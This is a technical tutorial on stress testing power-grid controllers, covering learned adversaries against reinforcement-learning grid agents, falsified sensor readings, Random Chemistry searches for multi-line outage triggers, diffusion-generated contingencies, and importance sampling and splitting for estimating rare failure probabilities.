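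Such a budget makes sense for studying a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose outages according to their natural frequency. For storms and equipment faults, the tester can add λ·log p(x_t | s_t) to the adversary's reward, where λ sets how strongly the reward penalizes unlikely events. A larger λ brings the search closer to AST.

### The 2021 attack on competition winners

Pan and colleagues attacked the KAIST and PARL agents, which won two 2020 grid competitions. They trained the adversary with PPO and compared it with two opponents that do not learn, one that cut a random line and one that favoured lines carrying more power. The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, over ten test scenarios of at most 864 steps (three days) each.

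| Opponent | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, 36-substation grid | PARL, 36-substation grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The learned adversary usually needed only one outage to cause a blackout. Its advantage was greatest against PARL, which it blacked out after about 35 simulated minutes, compared with more than eight hours when the line was chosen at random. Its advantage against KAIST on the larger grid was small. KAIST lasted 44 steps against the loaded-line opponent (standard error 4) and 35 against the learned adversary (standard error 6), so the two results are hard to tell apart.

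These controllers were also so easy to break that cutting random lines would have exposed the problem in a handful of runs. The study is good evidence that a learned adversary finds damaging outages faster than random testing does, but weak evidence that it finds rare failures that random testing would miss.

Pan and colleagues then used the adversary for *adversarial training*, in which a controller trains while an opponent attacks it. They trained KAIST for 100 rounds without an opponent and another 100 against a fixed one. In the table below, each row is a training opponent and each column is a test opponent. The figures are again steps survived on the 36-substation grid.

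| Training opponent | No opponent | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random outages helped the controller last longer under random outages but gave no protection against the learned adversary. Training against the learned adversary helped in every test condition. The same grid then ran much longer without a blackout under the same kind of attack, so many of the earlier blackouts must have been avoidable.

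The 333 steps probably overstate the controller's robustness, because the test adversary was apparently the one used in training, and the experimenters did not train a new one against the improved controller. The gains against random outages are more convincing because the controller had not trained against them, but it still blacked out after little more than a day.

### Falsifying what the controller reads

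An adversary can also leave the grid alone and falsify the controller's measurements. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, did this to a published controller on the 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps. They wanted a way to measure robustness because the European Union's AI Act requires it of high-risk systems without setting out a detailed method. They compared three sources of false readings:

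- *Random errors.* At each step, with a set probability, one reading goes wrong for half an hour on average. A fifth of these errors set the reading to zero, and the rest multiply it by a random factor.
- *Gradient errors.* At every step, changes of up to 10 per cent in the readings make the controller's preferred action look worse to it.
- *Learned errors.* An adversary trained by reinforcement learning decides when to interfere. It can set readings to zero or a very large number, or use changes of up to 10 per cent to push the controller towards a particular action.

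Three of their robustness metrics express total reward, steps survived, and reward per action as percentages of the undisturbed result. Reward per action falls when false readings cause needless switching. Another metric counts how often false readings change the controller's action.

Their resilience metrics measure how long the reward falls, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. In one stretch under gradient errors, the reward fell for about 190 steps and recovered over about 110.

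| Source of errors | Steps survived, as a share of undisturbed | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Falls in reward per 1,000 steps | Area between curves per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | about 95% | 6.1 | 0.64 | 47 |
| Random, 40% chance per step | above 90% | 14.8 | 0.80 | 146 |
| Gradient | above 90% | 1.7 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Learned adversary | below 30% | 53.4 | 0.38 | 109 |

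The learned adversary did by far the most damage, but it could replace a reading with an absurdly large number, while the gradient method could change a reading by only 10 per cent. Some of the learned adversary's damage may therefore come from false readings that a simple plausibility check would catch.

The metrics in the last two columns are misleading unless they appear next to survival. The learned adversary caused the fewest falls in reward and a smaller area than random errors at 40 per cent, even though it cut survival by more than two-thirds. This is probably because a run that ends early leaves little time for the reward to fall and recover.

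Percentages of undisturbed performance can also hide differences in how long agents survive. In the 2021 study, the adversary trained against KAIST cut the survival time of the third-placed competition agent from 451 steps to 98, and that of a simple baseline agent from 128 to 27. Both kept a little over a fifth of their survival time, but under attack the first lasted eight hours and the second about two.

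### Opponents that do not learn

Grid papers also use the word "adversarial" for opponents that follow a fixed rule. The "adversarial attacker" in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) disconnects random lines. The paper compares a controller rewarded only for low line loading with controllers also rewarded for switching less and staying close to the grid's normal layout. The table shows the share of a week that each type survived on a 5-bus grid.

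| Controller | No outages | Up to two a day | Up to four a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | 83% | 59% | 66% |
| Several objectives | 95% | 98% | 90% |

The first controller survived longer with four outages a day than with two, and the second survived longer with two than with none. More outages shouldn't make the task easier, so the test is probably noisy. It had only two test scenarios, although the experiments used up to 20 random seeds. Lautenbacher and colleagues also picked the longest-surviving policy from a set for each seed, which favoured the second controller. The second controller's advantage under outages is large enough that some of it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

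Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained agents on a five-substation grid with and without Grid2Op's standard opponent, which causes random outages. They counted the training steps an agent needed before it completed a scenario and never failed it again in later checks. Agents that received the grid as a graph mostly needed about 0.1 million steps with the opponent, and between 0.5 and 1.6 million without it. This suggests that random outages make training more stable. But the checks ran without outages, so they don't measure how well the agents withstand them.

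### Adversarial training for voltage control

Adversarial training can also have the controller and the adversary learn together in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have applied this to voltage control, with a grid operator and an attacker as the players.

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, used a simpler attack that computes false voltage readings directly from the controller's neural network weights. Their controller sets inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps once an hour on a 123-bus distribution network. Every voltage should stay within 5 per cent of normal, and the attacker may shift each reading by up to 10 per cent of normal.

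They compared two versions of the attack. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) makes one jump in the direction that most favours a bad action. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. Over 50 simulated days, a controller without adversarial training had 650 voltage violations with no attack, 3,000 under FGSM and 5,437 under PGD. However, FGSM lowered the controller's reward more, to −23.3 compared with −20.0 under PGD, so which attack is stronger depends on the metric.

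The controller trained against FGSM had no violations under FGSM but 257 under PGD. The controller trained against PGD had none under either attack. Without an attack, both scored slightly higher than the ordinary controller (−6.9 and −6.7, compared with −7.1). Chung and Zhang tested only gradient attacks. An adversary that plans over several hours, for example by getting the controller to drain its batteries before the evening peak, might find weaknesses that PGD missed.

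### The adversary repeats one trick

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning tends to settle on an action that gives high reward early in training. Once it causes a blackout by cutting a particular line, it will usually keep cutting that line rather than try others. Ten logged blackouts that all involve the loss of that line amount to one finding.

When an adversary settles on one weakness, the logs show a single line accounting for nearly every attack, or a policy that puts almost all its probability on one action early in training. The tester can remove that line from the adversary's targets and train again. Repeating this until the adversary does no better than random outages gives a list of separate weaknesses.

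### A weak adversary makes the controller look strong

A controller can survive because the opponent hardly attacks. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller for a competition on a 118-bus grid. It chooses actions by optimization and short simulations rather than with a learned policy. The competition's opponent has a list of target lines in each of three regions and cancels an attack if any line on that region's list is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one listed line disconnected in each region.

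Across 764 week-long runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62, but completed runs rose only from 679 to 706 because missing lines also weaken the grid. Krame Kadurha and colleagues state that the attack counts measure exposure rather than resistance, and that an attacker free to choose other lines could exploit the gaps. Testers should record the number of attacks as well as survival, because survival figures alone would not show how few attacks took place.

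Results that improve as the test gets harder are another warning sign. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested a controller on a 14-bus grid against the scripted opponent described earlier. The controller's average survival figure rose from 95.1 after one initial outage to 99.1 after five, while the figure without a controller fell from 70.2 to 0.9. A grid that has lost five of its 20 lines should be harder to run, so a tester should check how many lines the opponent actually disconnected.

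An adversary can also be weak because it trained against a poor controller. Pan and colleagues trained one against the simple baseline agent, and the third-placed competition agent survived 409 of its 451 steps when attacked by it. The same agent survived only 98 steps against the adversary trained on KAIST.

Two tests help to detect a weak adversary. A learned adversary should shorten a controller's survival more than random outages with the same attack budget do, and it should defeat a controller with a known flaw. If the adversary fails either test, a controller's long survival against it is weak evidence of robustness.

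### Results change with the random seed

Training starts from random network weights and involves random exploration, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different agents. Some of the graph-based agents that Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues trained without an opponent needed an average of 1.6 million steps to become reliable, with a standard deviation of 2.47 million, over five runs. An agent that never became reliable was counted as taking 6 million steps. Four agents that took about 0.5 million steps and one that never became reliable would produce almost exactly these figures, though none of the five would have taken close to 1.6 million steps.

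Results also vary between adversary training runs. If one run in five finds a weakness, three runs will all miss it about half the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11 per cent of the time. The logs should therefore list every seed separately. For a safety test, the most damaging adversary matters more than the average one, because one reproducible failure is enough to show that a weakness exists.

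### The controller beats one adversary and loses to another

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained adversaries against controllers of a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The controller turns the turbines to reduce how much the front one's wake affects the rear one, and the adversary falsifies the readings of wind, turbine angle and power within fixed limits. In one scheme, called an arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. Some of the resulting controllers lost earlier abilities. One performed badly under ordinary random sensor noise, and another when the sensors were accurate.

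In the final comparison, the best arms-race controller's worst result was 7.9 per cent more power than turbines without wake steering. A controller trained only on random noise lost 39 per cent in its worst case. But the comparison included only the strongest adversary from each training scheme. Earlier in the arms race, adversaries had usually beaten the controllers they trained against, so an adversary trained against the winner might well do better. Quick and colleagues also warn that different training seeds would almost certainly give different results.

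Testers can expose overfitting and forgetting by saving every adversary and running each controller version against all of them. A controller that has overfitted to its training opponent scores well against that opponent and poorly against several others. A controller that has forgotten a defence loses to an adversary that a previous version could beat. The tests should also include random outages, runs with no attack, and a new adversary trained against the latest controller, because the saved adversaries learned to exploit earlier versions.

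## Searching for combinations of outages, compared with random sampling

Most adversaries trained against grid controllers cut one line at a time. Operators already plan for the loss of any single line, so a cascade on a well-run grid usually starts with two or more outages close together. A tester can search for dangerous combinations without considering timing, by choosing a set of lines, removing them all at once and running the simulator.

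Many sets of outages that cause a blackout include lines that make no difference. If losing lines A and B causes a blackout, losing A, B and C probably does too. A *minimal trigger* is a set of outages that causes a large cascade when no smaller subset of it does, so the set of A and B would count here, but the set of A, B and C would not. Rezaei and colleagues looked for minimal triggers on the Polish test model. They treated its 2,896 lines and transformers alike and kept the 5 per cent threshold for a large blackout.

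| Lines out | Possible sets | Minimal triggers | One trigger in every | Time to simulate every set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 million | 540 | 7,800 sets | 19 days |
| 3 | 4.0 billion | about 64,000 | 63,000 sets | 51 years |

The times are based on one processor and 0.4 seconds per simulation. Rezaei and colleagues checked every pair, so 540 is exact, but 64,000 is an estimate from their search.

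### Random Chemistry, step by step

Eppstein and Hines, in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, adapted an idea of Stuart Kauffman's for finding small groups of reacting molecules in a large mixture. The search starts with far more outages than a blackout needs and discards lines at random. Rezaei and colleagues used this version:

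1. Draw 80 lines at random, remove them all and run the simulator. Repeat with new draws until one causes a large blackout.
2. Draw 40 of those 80 lines at random and test them. If they cause no large blackout, draw another 40. After 20 failed tries, give up on this set and return to step 1.
3. Reduce the set in the same way to 20 lines, then 14, 10, 7 and 5.
4. Test every pair among the last five lines, then every triple, then every four, then all five. Stop at the first set that causes a large blackout. It is a minimal trigger, because the search has already tested its smaller subsets.

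The method is fast because one simulation of 80 outages tests 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples at once. Based on the counts in the table, a random set of 80 lines contains on average 0.4 minimal pairs and 1.3 minimal triples. Suppose the set contains only one trigger, a pair. A random half of the set includes both lines with probability (40 × 39)/(80 × 79), or about 1 in 4, so the first halving takes about four tries. All six reductions together take about 17 simulations, whereas testing the 3,160 pairs one by one would take about 1,600 on average.

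Larger triggers are harder to keep intact. A halving keeps all of a five-line trigger only 2.7 per cent of the time, so 20 tries in a row will all fail more than half the time. In Eppstein and Hines' successful trials, 50 per cent of the triggers were pairs, 30 per cent triples, 16 per cent sets of four and 4 per cent sets of five.

Eppstein and Hines defined failure differently, as at least 10 per cent of the buses separating from the main grid. Under this definition, the Polish model had 336 minimal pairs instead of 540. Their search needed about 151 simulations to find a pair and 251 to find a triple. Testing sets picked uniformly at random would have taken about 12,500 simulations for a pair and 150,000 for a triple.

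The best size for the starting set depends on the grid. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, described Random Chemistry as a form of group testing, a method first proposed for screening soldiers for syphilis by pooling their blood samples. On a synthetic model of the western United States with 12,706 lines, they found that starting from 96 lines made the search 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as starting from 320, although 97 per cent of the 96-line sets caused no blackout. Those failed starts take little time to simulate. For pairs of outages, a simulation that ended in a large blackout took about 29 times as long as one that did not.

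This difference also affects the choice of algorithm. Clarfeld and Eppstein tried a more systematic method, which puts the lines in random order and repeatedly halves the list to find one member of a trigger at a time. It needed fewer simulations per trigger than Random Chemistry (56 against 68) but took longer (149 seconds against 134), because more of its simulations were slow blackout runs. In *Group Testing for Efficiently Sampling Hypergraphs When Tests Have Variable Costs*, Clarfeld and Eppstein (2020) found the same trade-off on artificial problems. The systematic method might be faster in Grid2Op, where a blackout ends the run early and runs without one take longer.

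### From triggers to risk

Rezaei and colleagues measured risk as the load that customers lose on average at a random moment, counting only blackouts of at least 5 per cent. Monte Carlo sampling estimates this by averaging the losses over its random draws. Random Chemistry finds triggers without regard to their probability, so the probabilities enter afterwards:

R̂_k = (m̂_k / n_k) · Σ_d S(d) · Π_{i in d} p_i

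The sum runs over the n_k different triggers of k lines that the search found. S(d) is the size of the blackout that trigger d causes, and p_i is the probability that line i is out. m̂_k is the estimated total number of such triggers, so the fraction in front scales the sum up to allow for the ones the search missed. Rezaei and colleagues added together the results for k = 2 and k = 3.

The product of the p_i is the probability that the trigger's lines are out, whatever the state of the others. The formula therefore covers every larger set that contains the trigger, and it assumes the same blackout size for all of them (the *superset assumption*). Suppose lines 1, 2 and 3 form a trigger on a five-line grid. Lines 4 and 5 can be in four states, whose probabilities add up to 1. If the blackout is equally large in all four, the risk is S · p_1 · p_2 · p_3.

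Rezaei and colleagues tested the assumption by adding each possible third line to each of the 540 pairs, which took 1.56 million simulations. Most of the resulting blackouts were between 1.9 per cent smaller and 0.9 per cent larger than the blackout caused by the pair alone. The assumption overstated the risk from triple outages by 2.5 per cent and the total risk by 0.6 per cent. The formula counts a set twice if it contains two triggers, but only 1.4 per cent of the sets did.

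The estimated number of triggers of size k, m̂_k, is based on how often the search finds the same trigger again. If numbered balls are drawn at random from a jar of N and each is put back, the expected number of different balls after i draws is N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^i), so N can be estimated from how often balls repeat. Some triggers turn up more often than others, so Rezaei and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve. It gave the correct 540 for pairs and about 64,000 for triples.

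That curve did not work on the western US model, where the search found too few repeats among the triples. Clarfeld and colleagues could only estimate that there were between 200,000 and 290,000 triples. They also found that the search under-samples triples containing the most common pairs of lines, which corrects Eppstein and Hines' earlier claim that it samples evenly.

### The comparison with Monte Carlo sampling

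Rezaei and colleagues ran both methods on the Polish model. The intervals are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the total risk, in kilowatts. The risk is this small, even though a single blackout can reach thousands of megawatts, because the grid works normally almost all the time.

| | Random Chemistry | Monte Carlo sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs found | 540 | 440 |
| Minimal triples found | 38,212 | 41 |
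| Risk interval after 1 million simulator calls | 50.07–50.36 kW | 44.5–62.8 kW |
| Risk interval after 20 million calls | 50.46–50.49 kW | 48.3–52.3 kW |
| Estimate of total risk | 50.5 kW | 50.3 kW |

The counts in the first two rows may come from different numbers of simulations. *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems*, by Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines, reports a million search runs averaging 47 simulations each, which would be about 47 million simulations. Its Monte Carlo runs stopped at 20 million. This difference of about two to one cannot explain a gap of more than 900 to one in triples.

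Monte Carlo sampling found few triples because each one is very improbable. At one outage per line per year, exactly the three lines in a given triple are out in about one in a trillion draws. The sampler skipped the simulator whenever fewer than two lines were out, so its 20 million simulator calls correspond to roughly 450 million draws. With 64,000 minimal triples, it would be expected to find about 30, close to the 41 it found.

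The risk estimate from Random Chemistry also settled sooner, after about 100,000 simulator calls, or 11 hours on one processor. The Monte Carlo estimate had not fully settled after 20 million calls, which would take 92 days.

The narrow intervals for Random Chemistry overstate its accuracy. Its interval after a million calls does not contain its later estimate of 50.5 kW, although the estimate shifted by only about half a per cent. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the drift to an improving estimate of the number of triples. The intervals miss this error because they come from resampling the triggers already found, which captures sampling noise but not mistakes in the method's assumptions.

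### The triples carry almost none of the risk

Minimal triples accounted for 0.8 per cent of the estimated risk (0.4 kW), and pairs for the other 99.2 per cent. Even when exactly three lines were out, 96.7 per cent of the risk came from a dangerous pair plus a third line that was not needed.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. A triple is about 8,760 times less likely than a pair, because it needs one more line to be out at the same time, but there are only about 119 times as many minimal triples as minimal pairs. The triples also caused smaller blackouts in Clarfeld and colleagues' results, with a median of 3,372 megawatts against 7,624 for the pairs. Combining these figures puts the triples' risk at about 0.6 per cent of the pairs'.

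Random Chemistry and Monte Carlo sampling gave estimates of total risk within half a per cent of each other, although Random Chemistry found more than 900 times as many triples. Monte Carlo sampling also missed 100 of the pairs, presumably because their lines rarely fail. Random Chemistry is the faster way to estimate total risk under this disturbance model, but its long list of triples adds almost nothing to the estimate.

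### When the extra finds matter

The triples' 0.8 per cent share of the risk depends on the Polish model's invented outage rates. If every line failed ten times as often, the risk from pairs would rise a hundredfold and the risk from triples a thousandfold, raising the triples' share to about 7 per cent. Since the search does not use the rates, the tester can recalculate the risk from the same triggers without running the simulator again. With Monte Carlo sampling, the tester would have to draw a new sample or reweight the existing one, which contains only 41 minimal triples.

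Correlated outages have a similar effect. Besides the rise to around 9 per cent on the Polish grid, Clarfeld and colleagues found that the triples' share on the western US model rose from 3–5 per cent to 16–24 per cent under their strongest correlation. The increase would have been larger if the lines in a triple were as close together as those in a pair, but on the Polish model the median distance between lines was 122 kilometres for triples and 76 for pairs.

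The triggers also help explain how cascades start. In Eppstein and Hines' results, a single line appeared in a third of all minimal pairs, while most lines appeared in none. A search that excluded lines carrying less than 50 megawatts would have missed 12 per cent of the pairs and 49 per cent of the triples. In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) used simulated cascades, including ones that began with two outages, to map which failures tend to lead to which others. The next line to fail is often far away on the real grid.

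This kind of information can guide repairs. Rezaei and colleagues calculated that halving the outage probabilities of the three most influential lines would reduce the total risk by 33 per cent. When they instead rescheduled the power stations as if those three lines had half their real capacity, the risk fell by 61 per cent and operating costs rose by less than 2 per cent.

A list of triggers is valid only for the conditions under which the search ran. The Polish model had 39 minimal pairs at 75 per cent of the base load, 540 at 100 per cent and 378 at 115 per cent. The number fell at the highest load because the cheapest secure schedule then used more local generation and sent less power over long distances.

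### What a learned controller would change

None of these grids had a learned controller, and DCSIMSEP, the simulator used in these experiments, does not switch lines to stop a cascade. Eppstein and Hines sensibly suggested using the triggers as test cases for control systems, but adding a controller makes several of the search's assumptions less reliable.

The superset assumption is the most likely to fail, as the three-line example shows. Suppose one sensor fault lowers the controller's reading by 24 megawatts and another raises it by 10. If a line opens and the first fault occurs, the controller reads 96 megawatts and does nothing, and the whole load is lost. If the second fault also occurs, the controller reads 106 megawatts, cuts some load and prevents the cascade, so adding a disturbance to a minimal trigger has made it harmless.

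Additional outages can reduce the load lost even without a controller. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2014) describes a network where losing one line cuts off the entire load, but losing that line together with others cuts off none. Such cases seem to be rare on the large test grids, or the assumption would have failed Rezaei and colleagues' check. A learned controller could make them more common, because one more outage can push a line past the controller's activation threshold or lead the controller to choose a different switch.

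The search would then miss triggers, because a large set of outages that contains a trigger might not cause a cascading failure. The risk estimate could be too high or too low. Testers can check whether larger sets still cause failures by adding a random extra outage to some of the triggers found and running the controller on the result. Ten thousand such runs take a little over an hour at DCSIMSEP's speed, plus the controller's computing time.

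The search would also have to include single outages. It starts at pairs because engineers adjusted the test grids to survive any single loss, but they did so without the controller. A controller that rearranges substations or responds badly to one outage could leave the grid unable to survive some of those losses.

The tester also needs a suitable definition of failure, such as losing more than a set share of load. With Grid2Op's default, the run ends when the first customer is disconnected, so nearly every set of 80 outages would count as a blackout. The search would then tend to return sets that cut off one customer, which no controller could prevent. A threshold on the share of load lost excludes most of these sets.

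On a small grid, the tester can check every combination instead of searching. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* screened all 21,699 combinations of one to five lines on its 20-line grid. The controller survived better after more initial outages, but this may not mean that extra outages often help. The test also raised the load by 25 per cent, and the higher load and the opponent's attacks often ended a run in a single step. Cascades were very rare, so the results are weak evidence about how the controller affects them.

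### Generating severe combinations with a diffusion model

Random Chemistry has no memory, so each run starts from a fresh random set. A generative model can instead learn what dangerous sets look like and propose new ones. Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, used a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Their examples are lists with one number per line, where 1 means that the line is out. The method has four stages:

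1. Run an AC power-flow calculation for many operating states, with all lines in service and with each single line out.
2. Train a separate neural network on those results to predict how severe an outage is, then use it to score random sets of several outages.
3. Run the power-flow calculation on the sets with the highest scores and train the diffusion model on them, with more weight on the severe ones.
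4. For a new operating state, generate a few hundred sets and check each one with the power-flow calculation.

*A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) describes a separate method that also uses a diffusion model but generates single outages. On a 118-bus grid, 83 per cent of the generated outages fell in the more harmful half of the ranking. All 186 possible outages on that grid could easily have been checked, so generation becomes useful only for larger sets of possible outages.

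Mai and colleagues tested their model on four standard grids with 14 to 118 buses, using 200 operating states for each. The table gives the average severity of the worst 50 and 200 sets of outages on two of the grids, compared with sets chosen uniformly at random.

| Grid | Sets averaged | Diffusion model | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, 2–6 outages | worst 50 | 720 | 620 |
| 39 buses, 2–6 outages | worst 200 | 620 | 400 |
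| 118 buses, 2–15 outages | worst 50 | 430 | 250 |
| 118 buses, 2–15 outages | worst 200 | 310 | 130 |

The model is clearly better than random sampling at finding severe disruptions, but the results don't show that it is better at finding cascades, because the calculation stops after the initial outages and never trips an overloaded line. Severity is the largest change in flow on any line plus the largest deviation in voltage. The two have different units, and values in the hundreds mean that the flow term, evidently in megawatts, far outweighs the voltage term. The averages leave out sets of outages for which the power-flow calculation did not converge, about 13 per cent of those the model generated, and these may include some of the worst.

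For sets of six lines on the 39-bus grid, Mai and colleagues report a runtime of about half a second, compared with 197 minutes for testing every set. Most of that difference comes from checking only 200 sets, and checking 200 random sets would be about as fast, so the comparison in the table is more informative than the runtimes. Mai and colleagues did not compare their model with Random Chemistry.

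They also give a rule for how many sets to check. If each generated set is severe with probability at least p, then B independent sets are all harmless with probability at most (1 − p)^B. With p = 0.5, ten checks reduce that chance below 1 in 1,000. The value of p comes from earlier operating states, so the rule may fail on a state unlike them. The rule also covers only the chance of finding at least one severe set, so a model that proposed the same severe set every time would satisfy it.

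A second guarantee, about the share of generated sets that are severe, is wrong as stated. If the model reproduced the true distribution perfectly and "severe" meant the worst 10 per cent of sets, about 100 of 1,000 generated sets would be severe. The theorem implies that there would almost certainly be at least 500.

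## Estimating how probable the failures are

The rate at which a search finds failures depends on its settings. An adversary that blacks out the grid in every run may be exploiting an event that happens once a year or once in a million years, and its logs look the same in both cases.

Adaptive stress testing assigns a probability density to each path, and the probability of failure is the integral of that density over every path that fails. In the three-line example, the best path has a density of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, while the probability of failure over ten steps is 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. These two numbers aren't comparable, because a density changes with the unit of measurement.

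Rezaei and colleagues could compute that sum almost directly from their triggers, because each trigger is a set of outages with a known probability. Once the disturbance model includes measurement errors or load changes, there are infinitely many failure paths, and the tester has to estimate the sum from a sample. Bayesian Safety Validation does this with a surrogate model, which limits the method to problems with a few parameters, while rare-event sampling uses runs of the simulator itself.

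### Importance sampling and its weights

*Importance sampling* draws disturbances from a *proposal* q(x), a distribution that the tester designs to make failures common, and then corrects for the change. Let I(x) be 1 if the run f(x) violates the requirement and 0 otherwise. Then

P_fail = Σ I(x) · p(x) = Σ I(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous disturbances. The last expression is the average of I(x) · p(x)/q(x) over draws from q, so N runs give the estimate

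P̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(x_i) · w_i, where w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i).

The *weight* w_i is the probability of a disturbance under the real distribution p divided by its probability under the proposal q. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failing disturbance that p can.

Its accuracy depends on the weights of the failing runs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, derive the variance, from which it follows that

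relative standard error = √((w̄/P_fail − 1)/N).

Here w̄ is the average weight of the failures, with each failure counted in proportion to how often it naturally occurs. Monte Carlo sampling has w̄ = 1, so importance sampling needs fewer runs than Monte Carlo only if w̄ is below 1.

Take a single step of the three-line example. The proposal opens a line with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001, and it draws the measurement error from a normal curve centred at −2.5 standard deviations instead of zero. If a line opens and the error is z standard deviations, the weight is

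w = (0.001/0.5) · e^(2.5z + 3.125).

A failure at z = −2.5 therefore has a weight of 8.8 in 100,000, and one at z = −3 has a weight of 2.5 in 100,000. About a quarter of the runs fail, and their average weight is 2.5 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives the correct probability of 6.2 in a million. The value of w̄ is 4.8 in 100,000, so a relative standard error of 10 per cent requires about 670 runs. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 16 million runs for the same precision.

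Most of the reduction in runs comes from sampling the outage more often. A proposal that opened the line half the time but left the error's distribution unchanged would need about 32,000 runs. Opening the line every time would cut the number of runs from 670 to about 285, but if the controller could also fail with all three lines in service, the estimate would leave out those failures with no sign that they were missing.

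Longer runs are harder because the weights of the separate steps multiply. Using the same proposal at all ten steps would take about 39,000 runs, even if it shifted the error only when a line opened. Applying the proposal at one randomly chosen step and leaving the other nine to the disturbance model brings the number back to about 670, compared with 1.6 million for Monte Carlo sampling over ten steps. Each run's weight then has to use the total probability of drawing that run across all ten choices of step.

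### A failure region that the proposal misses

Suppose the controller also treats any reading above 136 megawatts as a sensor fault and does nothing. When the true flow is 120 megawatts, this second failure requires a sensor error of at least +2 standard deviations, which is more likely than the −2.5 that causes the first failure. The true failure probability per step rises to 29 in a million.

The proposal centred at −2.5 almost never produces such an error. In 670 runs, the chance of seeing at least one of the new failures is about 1 in 900. The tester will nearly always report 6.2 in a million, about a fifth of the true figure, with an estimated error of 10 per cent. If one of the new failures turns up, its weight is at least 6.8, and that single run pushes the estimate to about 1 per cent, roughly 350 times too high. The estimate is still right on average over a huge number of repetitions,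 but that doesn't help a tester who does the 670 runs only once.

Once the tester knows about both regions, they can easily fix the estimate by centring the error at −2.5 in half the runs and at +2 in the other half, and computing every weight from the combined density. About 800 runs then give an estimate with an error of 10 per cent.

### Learning the proposal with the cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal draws only failures, in their natural proportions: q*(x) = I(x) · p(x)/P_fail. Every run would then have a weight of exactly P_fail, and one run would be enough. Nobody can use q* directly, because it requires the answer in advance. The *cross-entropy method* looks for the closest match to q* within a family of distributions that have adjustable parameters v:

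1. Draw runs from the current proposal and compute the robustness score of each.
2. Set a threshold at, say, the tenth percentile of the scores, or at zero if the percentile is already negative.
3. Choose the v that maximises Σ w_i · log q(x_i; v) over the runs at or below the threshold. These are the *elite* runs.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Freeze the proposal, draw a fresh batch of runs and compute the weighted estimate.

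In the three-line example, with the score based on the reading, the tester could fix the outage probability at 0.5 and let the method adjust the centre of the error distribution. With 1,000 runs a round, the centre should move from 0 to about −1.40, then −2.59, then −2.82, which is the average error among real failures. Starting from the true outage rate would fail, because only about one run in 1,000 would contain an outage and the rest would all get the same score.

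The method can also converge on one failure region. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe this problem in an earlier technique that moved a single proposal towards the best sample so far. They keep several proposals and weight each run using its average density under all of them, so a run does not get an enormous weight just because its density under one proposal is low.

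The proposal also needs heavy enough tails. If the storm from the earlier version of the example doubles the spread of the measurement error, a normal proposal with the old spread gives an error of −8 a weight about 2,700 times that of an error of −2.5. The weights keep growing further into the tail, and the variance of the estimate is infinite. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a heavy-tailed component to the proposal and reduces its share as the rounds proceed. It also starts with 20 components, and the fitting removes redundant ones. On the paper's test problems, this was faster and more accurate than the standard method, though a component can still cover only regions that some early run has reached.

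### Splitting and subset simulation

*Splitting* leaves the disturbance model alone and reuses the runs that get closest to failure:

1. Choose levels of progress towards failure, such as one line lost, three lines lost and 5 per cent of load lost.
2. Start many runs from the disturbance model and save the simulator's state whenever a run first reaches the first level.
3. Start several new runs from each saved state with fresh random draws, and record the fraction that reach the next level.
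4. Continue to the last level and multiply the fractions.

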